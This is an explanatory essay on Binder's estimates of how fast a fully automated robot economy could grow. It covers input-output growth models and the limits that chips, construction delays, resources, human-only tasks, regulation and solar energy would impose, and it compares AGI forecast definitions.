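Here is an invented economy with two products, machines and energy. The same kind of machine can either build machines or generate energy.

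| Product | Machines needed to make one unit a year | Energy used per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose the economy has 150 machines, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

1. If 100 machines work in factories, they make 100 new machines a year and use 200 units of energy.
2. The other 50 machines generate 4 units each, which is exactly the 200 units the factories need.
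3. Of the 100 new machines, 15 replace those that wear out. The other 85 are growth.

The growth rate is therefore 85/150, or about 0.57 a year. The same answer comes from adding up all the machines that it takes to make one machine a year, including those in the power stations:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+2\times 0.25}-0.1\approx 0.57.$$

New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds during the year and the economy doubles in about 15 months.

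This result depends on having the right mix of machines. If only 25 of the 150 machines generated energy, they would supply enough for 50 new machines a year, however many machines worked in the factories. After replacing the 15 that wore out, the economy would grow by 35 machines a year, or 23%, until somebody moved machines into power generation or built more for it. Today's economy has the same problem on a larger scale, because it has many shops and offices but relatively few factories that make machine tools.

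### From two products to 398 industries

An input-output table records what each industry in a real economy buys from every other industry to make its product, as the small table above does for the invented economy. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief predicted, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could mobilise for war. The US government still surveys businesses every five years to update them, and the latest full set covers 2017.

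In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses the 2017 tables for 398 industries to calculate a von Neumann growth rate for the United States. The equation is

$$x=Fx+Wx+gKx.$$

Here $x$ lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, $F$ gives the goods an industry uses up, such as the electricity in a smelter, $K$ gives the equipment and buildings it needs, and $W$ gives the replacements it must buy as those wear out. All output goes into inputs, replacements or expansion, with none left for households or exports. A computer finds the mix of industries that can grow together at the highest rate, $g$.

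The figures for equipment and buildings come from other government tables, which sort them into about 60 types. These tables divide the economy into only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. He also adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry uses but doesn't own. That raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

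American GDP gives a rough check on Binder's growth rate of 61% a year, which assumes free labour and equipment used as it is today. GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion. If all of it had gone into new capital of the kinds in his model, the existing $34 trillion would have grown by 57% in a year, or by roughly half after replacing what wore out. Binder's figure should be somewhat higher than this estimate, because his economy concentrates on the industries that multiply fastest.

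This also helps explain why real economies grow so slowly. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the United States produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more would achieve little today because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories, but a robot economy could build robots to staff them.

### The cost of replacing workers

Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds an industry for each. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 at car-like production volumes. It works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, so its work is worth about $260,000 a year and it would pay for itself in six weeks.

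For computing, he uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that $10^{15}$ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight GPUs can do about 30 times that. Because people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server could replace roughly 130 of them. Binder puts its cost at $425,000, including its share of the data centre. At $70,000 per worker, it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. (Binder says about one week, but the difference hardly matters.)

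Binder revised his figures on 9 May 2026 to make the robot and computing costs more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The revised rates are:

| Use of equipment | Growth a year, free labour | Growth a year, with robots and computing | Doubling time | Growth a year, if those cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 |
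| Near-continuous, with realistic stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could maintain equipment faster than people, but machines would still need to cool down and have their tools changed. He assumes that machines wear out with age, not use. If wear rose in step with output, growth with near-continuous use would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower.

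The cost of labour matters more than Binder suggests. In an article published that August, he wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his revised table, that increase cuts growth by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. That is still remarkably fast, so his main conclusion holds.

A tenfold increase isn't a very severe test, either. Robots working at a quarter of human speed, like the teleoperated arm in PhAIL's test, would cost as much for the same work as full-speed robots at four times the price. Computing needs are even less certain, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. An AI worker might therefore need 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes. One server would then replace only one or two people and take nearly five years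 to pay for itself, and building data centres could become the slowest part of growth. Binder argues that the central estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because specialised AI already does many tasks with much less computing than a brain would need. The cost of a given level of ability has also been falling quickly.

### An economy made mostly of factories

The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's:

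| Industry | Share of output now | Share at fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Robots and data centres together take up less than 2% of output. On Binder's cost figures, the main constraint is how fast the economy can produce buildings, machinery and metal, so producing humanoids faster would hardly help.

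The results don't seem to be specific to the United States. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data that divide each economy into 45 industries. Germany is lowest at 0.39 a year, and the average is 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. The American figure is also 0.54 on these data, compared with 0.61 on the detailed tables, so the coarser data probably understate every country's figure slightly.

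Binder holds production methods fixed at those of 2017, when labour was expensive and firms bought costly machines to save it. With cheap robot labour, firms could go back to simpler equipment and use more workers. They could also do without offices and driver's cabs. American industry in 1947 used so much less capital for its output that its von Neumann growth rate was more than twice that of 2017. Allowing for such changes, but not for new technology, Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months. The estimate for 2017 methods is more reliable, since nobody knows how well a modern factory could mix in the methods of 1947.

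Growth this fast would also change which equipment is worth buying. In von Neumann's model, the interest rate normally equals the growth rate, as QuantEcon explains. If money invested elsewhere returns 60% a year, a cheaper machine that lasts five years would be a better choice than a more expensive one that lasts thirty.

### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. The United States lacks that mix and has almost no robot workers. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder starts with a simple model in which investors build a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy.

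Let $Y$ be today's yearly output, which stays constant, and let $K$ be the automated sector's capital, which starts at zero. The sector reinvests everything it makes and so grows at rate $g$. It also receives a share $s$ of today's output each year as new investment:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=gK+sY.$$

The solution is

$$K(t)=\frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right).$$

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. If producing $Y$ takes capital worth $k$ years of output, this happens when $K=kY$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for time gives

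$$t=\frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{gk}{s}\right).$$

Binder uses $k=3$, about the ratio in the American economy now. For $s$ he uses 13%, roughly the share of output that goes into buildings, equipment and housing. With $g=0.6$,

$$t=\frac{1}{0.6}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{0.6\times 3}{0.13}\right)=\frac{\ln 14.8}{0.6}\approx 4.5\text{ years}.$$

The formula gives these times for other values:

| Share of output invested | $g=0.3$ | $g=0.6$ | $g=1.2$ |
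|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

When $g$ is 0.6, cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the time. In the 4.5-year case, outside investors supply only about a fifth of the capital, and the automated sector builds the rest. A small country or a group of companies could therefore start the process without much outside help, provided the sector could make everything it needed.

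The 13% includes new houses and the replacement of worn-out buildings and machines. If all of it went to the automated sector, the old economy would start to shrink, although the model treats it as constant. If 5% went to the automated sector instead, output would double after six years.

The values of $g$ and $k$ are also hard to reconcile. Capital worth three years of output produces a third of its own value each year, so it can't grow by 60% a year just by reinvesting. An automated sector made up mainly of factories would need capital worth only around 1.7 years of output, and total output would then double after 3.6 years. Three years is the better figure if the sector has to match today's whole range of products, including housing. The two problems shift the estimate in opposite directions, so 4.5 years is a reasonable but imprecise middle figure.

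Binder's full model tracks 71 groups of industries separately. Each can produce only as much as its existing capital allows, and people's consumption stays at today's level. A hypothetical planner allocates new capital to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows most slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

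| Energy output compared with today | Equipment used as today | Near-continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If equipment is used as much as it is today, the first doubling takes about as long as in the simple model, and so does the second (1.9 years, compared with just under 1.8). Near-continuous use shortens the doubling times more than the simple model would suggest, partly because existing plants can produce more from the first day. None of these times allows for construction delays or scarce materials, which would lengthen them.

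Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and a house isn't much use for building a factory. Letting people consume more would add a longer delay. With near-continuous use, energy output would double in 2.6 years if the economy invested up to half its output, 3.8 years if up to 30%, and just under six years if up to 20%.

In the model, more than 20 million robots are at work by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The fourth-year figure is close to what Denain and Rivière think human-run factories could build after a jump in demand. The later growth depends on robots expanding the mines, power plants and factories that supply them.

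A real economy has no planner, so investors would have to find the right mix through prices. Binder expects them to bid up machinery prices and construction wages, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Factories might even hire more people while the boom lasted. Mistakes and shortages would presumably make the transition slower than it would be under a planner.

### What the calculation takes for granted

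Binder assumes AI and robots that can already do all the work of production, and calculates what would follow. His tables show how many dollars of labour go into a tonne of copper or a new power station, but contain no evidence that a robot could supply that labour. Binder himself says that current AI is not close to AGI. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". I agree. The calculation is useful against the claim that factories and machines couldn't multiply that fast even with unlimited labour, but it gives no reason to expect unlimited labour soon.

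Economic theory broadly supports this. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Their result, like Binder's, is about production that machines can do entirely by themselves.

Growth could be much slower if automation is only partial. Jones and Tonetti, who model how automation has driven past growth, describe tasks as "weak links" that limit total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth falls sharply, even though the machines doing those tasks keep getting better. On this view, if a robot economy still needed people for a few jobs, those jobs would soon limit its growth.

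Binder replies that production could grow a lot first. If people had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At a doubling time of 11 to 15 months, that would take about four or five years, which he thinks is long enough to automate the last tasks too. The arithmetic is right if any freed worker can learn the remaining job and get to where it is. But the leftover work Lee describes is scattered across mines and crawl spaces and often takes rare skills, so growth might stall well before 20-fold. Even so, the weak links would prevent a huge change in the economy only if growth stalled after just two or three doublings.

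Nobody seems to have published an independent check of Binder's numbers. He did the comparison with other countries himself, and Forethought's estimate of about a year isn't fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and their capital. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, helped with every part of Binder's project. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he says that he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendices contain the equations and many of the choices behind the results, such as which existing industries stand in for a robot factory, so an error there could change the growth rates. The government data are public, so someone with a laptop and some time could rerun the main calculation.

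## What could slow the growth of a robot economy

A limit can postpone growth, slow it down or stop it. An economy that doubles every year becomes about 1,000 times as large in ten years. If growth starts two years late, the economy becomes only 256 times as large in that time. If each doubling takes two years, it becomes 32 times as large. If it runs out of something essential at 20 times its original size, it stops growing there.

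Binder's main growth rates allow for the cost of robots and computing, but leave out construction time, worsening mines and the law.

### Chips

A robot economy needs chips to run its AI, and chip production is slow to expand. A factory for advanced chips costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each costs around $300 million and reaches the customer 12 to 18 months after the order. Engineers at a new factory then usually need another year or two to raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

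AGI could speed up planning, fault-finding and the training of technicians in chipmaking. At first it could do little to speed up production of the optical parts that ASML's suppliers make, or to shorten the months that each test wafer spends in the factory. SEMI, the chip industry's trade body, expects capacity for the most advanced chips to grow by about 14% a year, doubling roughly every five years. One estimate from inside the industry is that, even with capable humanoids, AGI would raise that growth rate by only 20 to 30% in its first two or three years, to about 17 or 18% a year. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years.

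That estimate is a guess from experience, and it covers such a short period that a low number was almost inevitable. A company that started building a chip factory the day AGI arrived would barely have finished it three years later. The estimate is a poor guide to the tenth year, because by then robots could have built many more factories for lenses, printing machines and chips.

People usually reply that chips are a small part of what a robot economy has to build. This is true in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, counting what its suppliers need. Computing takes about ten days and electricity about a month. So if chips became scarce, investors could spend several times as much on them without using up much of the economy's output.

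But money can't always shorten the wait. Lithography machines, like the ball bearings in NASA's lunar factory, may be a small item that is very hard to make. Binder says he hasn't studied the chip industry in detail, and that a bottleneck there could be hidden within a larger sector in his tables.

A rough calculation shows when chips might start to matter. Suppose a robot economy begins by using a tenth of the world's AI chips and can gradually take over the rest. It grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, and the chip supply at 0.16. It will need every chip after

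$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{0.6-0.16}\approx 5.2\text{ years},$$

when it is about 23 times its original size. From then on it can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless each chip does more work. If the efficiency of AI programs kept doubling in a year or less, as Forethought thinks it does now, the total work the chips could do would grow faster than the economy, and this shortage would never arrive. Robots could also use cruder chips from older factories.

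A limited supply of chips would therefore slow growth for long only if AI programs stopped becoming more efficient or robots needed much more computing than Binder assumes. Otherwise, it would mainly delay growth in the first few years.

### Construction delays

The steel and machinery in a half-built factory produce nothing until it is finished, and the lost output is greater when the economy is growing quickly. An economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year becomes almost five times as large during a two-year construction project.

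Binder sets out the simplest case in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Let $a$ be the growth rate with no delay, and let every new factory take $\tau$ years to start work. Investors pay for the factories that open today out of the output of $\tau$ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of $e^{g\tau}$. The actual growth rate $g$ is therefore the solution of

$$g=a\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

With a delay of half a year, this gives:

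| Growth rate without delay | Growth rate with delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2.4 | 1.27 | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |

The same delay reduces the growth rate of the slowest-growing of these economies by about a fifth, and that of the fastest by nearly half. It can't stop growth entirely, because the slower an economy grows, the less a delay reduces its growth rate.

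The length of the delays is harder to estimate. Customers now wait years for a large power transformer, but most of that time is spent in a queue, since making one takes about three months. Binder counts only production time, arguing that a long queue doesn't mean slow production. That is reasonable once manufacturers have expanded, but before that, a rush to build robots would lengthen the queues. In his fastest scenario, he also assumes that AGI eliminates all the time companies spend on permits.

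A building's materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait about half the time it takes to build. A factory that takes six months to build therefore has an average delay of about three months. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tries a range of average delays, assuming equipment runs almost continuously. Average delays of three months for equipment and a year for buildings cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.57, so a doubling takes about 15 months instead of 11. Delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings cut it to 0.46, so a doubling takes 18 months.

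Delays do more harm while today's economy is turning into a robot economy. Using his model of that change, Binder calculates when energy output would reach two and four times its present level:

| Most that the economy invests | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of output | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and over 10 years |

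With a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, more than three times its own length, because each round of construction depends on the one before. A plant that makes machine tools has to open before its tools can equip the next plant.

So construction time delays fast growth and lowers its rate. The size of both effects depends on how quickly robots could build. Binder thinks round-the-clock crews could finish most large structures in three to six months, while most factories now take one to two years. If robots built no faster than people do, the one-year column would be the better guide for many industries.

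### Minerals, oil and electricity

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, includes the objection that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources the world now uses than it has. Thirtyfold growth is just under five doublings, which Binder's economy could complete within a decade or so.

A growing robot economy could run short of oil. About half of all recoverable oil is left, or roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that an economy twice today's size would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels while building its new factories, machines and roads, and that one five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas would last longer, and coal much longer still, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

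Metals are less of a problem. Copper ore mined in 1900 averaged about 2% copper, and today's averages about 0.5%. Binder estimates that the average would fall to 0.25% in an economy five times today's size and to about 0.15% in one ten times today's size. At 0.25%, miners would have to dig and crush twice as much rock as they do now for each tonne of copper, which would take roughly twice as much equipment.

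Copper mining might become impractical once ore contains only around 0.1% copper. Richer ores contain grains of copper minerals that a mill can separate from the rock. In poorer rock, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy thirty times the size of today's would probably reach that point if it used copper as freely as people do now, but it could use aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium also makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

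Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on overall growth. Binder finds that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780. With his realistic figures for all metals, the rate falls by about 0.02.

Replacing fossil fuels costs much more growth. Binder recalculates the rate for different sources of energy, using the costs he expects in 2030 for nuclear and solar power:

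| Source of energy | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The solar figure is too high because four hours of batteries won't last a night, as Binder accepts. But growth would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards after a switch to nuclear or solar power.

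*The AI Industrial Explosion* then combines the limits, again for equipment in near-continuous use:

| What the calculation includes | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also twice the equipment for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also a typical amount of consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

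Consumption makes the biggest difference in this table, and how much to consume is a choice. But the table's assumption about energy is lenient. Binder's allowance for mining and fuel, which is meant to cover a switch to renewable power, lowers growth to 0.70, while his own figure for solar power is 0.45. If solar power replaced that allowance and delays reduced growth by about the same proportion as before, growth would be nearer 0.4, and the economy would take about 21 months to double, even with no consumption.

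Scarce resources lower a robot economy's growth rate, metals by a little and energy by a lot, but none of them would stop growth in its first few doublings.

### Tasks that machines can't do

The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that rich countries find it very hard to sustain growth of even 3% a year. Binder answers that these countries depend on new ideas for growth because they can't manufacture workers. An economy that can build its own workers could grow by building more, even without new ideas. That answer works only if the machines can do all the jobs that production needs.

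If people still have to do a fraction $f$ of the work, output can rise to $1/f$ times its old level before labour runs short. This gives Binder's ceiling of 20 when people still do one task in 20. For example, suppose a hundred workers are split evenly across 20 tasks, with five on each. As machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 95 workers who did them can join the five on the last task, which then has 20 times as many workers as before.

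The ceiling drops quickly if only some of those 95 can do the last task:

| Displaced workers who can do the last task | Workers on it | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 20 times |
| Half | 52.5 | 10.5 times |
| A quarter | 28.75 | 5.75 times |
| A tenth | 14.5 | 2.9 times |

In the bottom row, output doesn't even double twice.

Economists who expect slow growth stress such weak links, arguing that the scarcest input governs output. How strictly this holds depends on whether plentiful things can replace scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0, nothing can replace anything else. For values below 1, if machines become unlimited and every worker can move, a standard model of tasks gives a ceiling of

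$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With one task in 20 left to people, that is 20 when $\sigma=0$ and 400 when $\sigma=0.5$. Binder's figure of 20 thus rests on a conservative assumption about substitution, but an optimistic one about how many people could do the remaining work.

History supports the economists' view that the number of automated tasks matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

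They forecast far slower growth from AI than Binder does, with output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060. They provisionally estimate that automation has taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, it would take more than a century for the share of tasks not yet automated to fall from half to one in 20. Binder starts from an economy that has already automated its production. Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how quickly machines learn the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from Binder's industrial data.

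The two also measure different things. When machines make goods very cheaply, people spend a larger share of their income on services that still need a person, such as childcare. GDP could then rise slowly while the output of steel and electricity doubled every year or two. Binder forecasts physical output, whose growth does not depend on these services.

If a few jobs always required people, the economy would still grow explosively to some multiple of its present size, but its growth would then slow to about that of the human workforce. How large it became before slowing would depend on how many people could do those jobs.

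### Experiments that more thinking can't hurry

Some physical tests take a fixed time, no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. To learn whether a bearing lasts a year, somebody has to run it for a year or find a harsher test that gives the same result sooner. Solar panel makers, for example, keep panels at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours. This speeds up damage from heat and damp, but it can miss faults caused by years of wind or cold nights.

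Chemistry and biology also limit how fast some work can be done. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Purifying copper with electricity takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes. Cell cultures for medicines take 30 to 60 days. Binder assumes that AGI could cut the time to make an advanced wafer from three months to one.

Simulation can replace some of these tests, but it is limited in fields like chipmaking, where a small change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later through interactions that nobody can model well. Some defects appear only when a factory makes large numbers of wafers.

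AI would speed up research more where many independent trials are enough than where each trial depends on the result of the one before. Suppose each production run takes three months and an engineer then needs a month to analyse it. An AI that did the analysis in a minute would shorten ten runs in sequence from 40 months to 30. If the factory could do all ten runs at once, the results would arrive after three months, but no run could use the results of the others.

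Experiment time matters less for Binder's basic forecast than it seems to, because that forecast uses existing production methods. It could delay the start, since companies would have to test robots and get new chip factories working. It would also slow the later improvements that Forethought expects to accelerate growth by making robots easier to build, because each better design would need testing. But robots could keep building factories of the old kind during those tests.

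### Law and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology, developing useful products with it, and widespread adoption. They argue that adoption is slow because people, organisations and laws have to change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

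The electrification of factories is an example. A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who just swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after firms had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor to suit the order of production, and reorganised the work.

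Binder replies that AGI workers would be more like newly arrived skilled labourers than a new kind of engine, so firms would have less to reorganise. He also argues that a few more years for adoption hardly change the forecast, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that comparison, because trying a chatbot is much cheaper than buying a computer. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

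Binder's stronger point is that an automated sector could grow without existing firms having to change. In his simple growth model, the new sector expands beside the old economy with little outside investment. If most existing firms hesitate, growth starts later but is no slower once the new sector is large. The sector would still need land, mines and power stations, though, where accidents kill people and governments already regulate heavily.

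The effect of regulation depends on its form. If every new plant needed a permit that took a year, companies could apply a year early and lose little. But if officials could approve only 50 plants a year, the economy could add only 50 a year, however many robots were available to build them. Growth would become linear, as it does for a factory that depends on a fixed supply of imports. A ban would stop growth wherever governments enforced it.

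Binder doubts that a ban would hold. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." A country that held back would quickly fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested only half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years.

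Competition between countries makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but a handful of governments could delay growth for years if they agreed to, as long as a few firms control essential parts of the supply chain. ASML has never sold its most advanced chipmaking machines to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, hasn't allowed it. A country that wanted a robot economy might similarly be unable to buy the chips. The governments restricting supply would have the most influence at the beginning, before other countries had built their own supply chains. Rivalry can also slow the spread of robots, as it did when the United States banned some Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

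### How fast solar power could multiply

Even with perfect robots and no laws, a solar-powered economy couldn't grow faster than its solar panels could pay for themselves in energy. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If all its output goes into building more of the same system and the payback time is $T$, the growth rate can't exceed $1/T$, and the doubling time can't be shorter than

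$$T\ln 2\approx 0.69\,T.$$

Today's silicon panels take about a year to pay back their energy, which would allow a doubling about every eight months. Counting the batteries and everything that suppliers need makes the payback longer. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gets 1.57 years for solar power in a fully electric economy, and so a doubling time of at least 13 months. For that economy as a whole he gets a growth rate of 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. This means that solar power as people build it now is close to being the slowest part of the system. (Published payback times often look shorter, because many studies credit the panel with all the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity.)

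Most of the material in a modern panel is there to make it last 25 years, which would be a waste in an economy that doubled every few months. Binder therefore designed a panel to last a single year, with help from Claude. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, unrolls across the ground and is held down with steel staples. Iron batteries store power for the night, and an aluminium line carries it 1,000 kilometres. Making all this takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt that the system delivers on average. A watt is one joule a second, so the payback time is

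$$\frac{900{,}000\text{ J}}{1\text{ J/s}}=900{,}000\text{ seconds}\approx 10.4\text{ days}.$$

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. Normally a factory spreads that cost over decades of production, but in a rapidly growing economy most factories are new and have made very little yet. Faster growth therefore raises the energy cost of each panel. Binder allows for this by adding a term that increases with the growth rate. With $g$ measured per day, the fastest possible growth satisfies

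$$g\,(10.4+154\,g)=1.$$

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. With transport delays added, the shortest doubling times for the four designs he considers are between about ten days and a month.

These figures are limits on energy production alone, and they depend on parts that nobody has yet made at scale. The panel uses two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that companies are still trying to make durable. One of the battery's catalysts has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours.

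Even if energy became free, other industries would hold the economy back. With today's technology and fossil fuels, Binder's model gives a growth rate of 1.15 after he removes offices and other things that only human workers need. Free energy raises the rate to only about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, because steel and machine tools then become the slowest part. Better technology could speed those up too, but Binder says that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, are much harder to analyse than solar panels. His energy figures therefore allow a doubling time of a few weeks at the fastest, but that limit gives little idea of what robots would achieve.

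Materials for the panels would start to run short well before sunlight did. At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's current power use, the design would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Iodine also exists in seawater, and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder's table suggests that copper would become scarce by about 1,000 terawatts, when panels would cover about a sixth of the land and the system would need 90% of known copper reserves. Binder himself says this would happen later, only after panels had covered most of the land.

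Land is a firmer limit. By Binder's figures, covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times what the world uses today. That is a little over eight doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would run out of land in less than nine years. To keep growing, it would then need to put panels on the oceans or in space, or use another source of energy.

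## When forecasters expect machines to manage without people

Binder's calculations start from the day when robots can do all the work of production, but they don't include an estimate of when that will be. Forecasts of AGI don't give that date either, because most of them define AGI in a way that requires little or no physical ability.

### What "AGI" has to be able to do

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions on the subject. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) needs no robot. One system has to pass four tests, all of them, in the wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, "easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

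- pass for a person in a typed conversation, by the standard of an old chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize
- work out what the pronouns refer to in at least 90% of a set of ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

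Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test. The system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions. One successful demonstration is enough.

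The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses a third definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so plumbing and nursing don't count.

| Definition | Physical ability required | Latest median date |
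|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general | Assemble one model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Metaculus dates are from 26 July 2026. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave a median chance of 80%. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

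The latest date in the table therefore belongs to a definition with no physical requirement. The institute's definition requires much more mental ability than Metaculus's does, and the institute asked different people, so anyone who reads these dates as forecasts about robots will get the order wrong.

The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, but that gap doesn't isolate the time robotics will add, because the harder question also has different conversation, knowledge and programming tests. The gap has also changed for reasons unconnected with robots. In July 2025 the median for the weakly general system was May 2027, and in August 2025 the median for the general one was July 2032. A year later the gap had shrunk from just over five years to just over four, almost entirely because the weakly general system's date had moved nearly 16 months later.

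That slip is odd after a year in which AI improved so much. One likely reason is the question's detailed requirements. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and the SAT test allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Somebody also has to run all the tests on one system and announce the result, so the date partly depends on whether forecasters expect anyone to do that.

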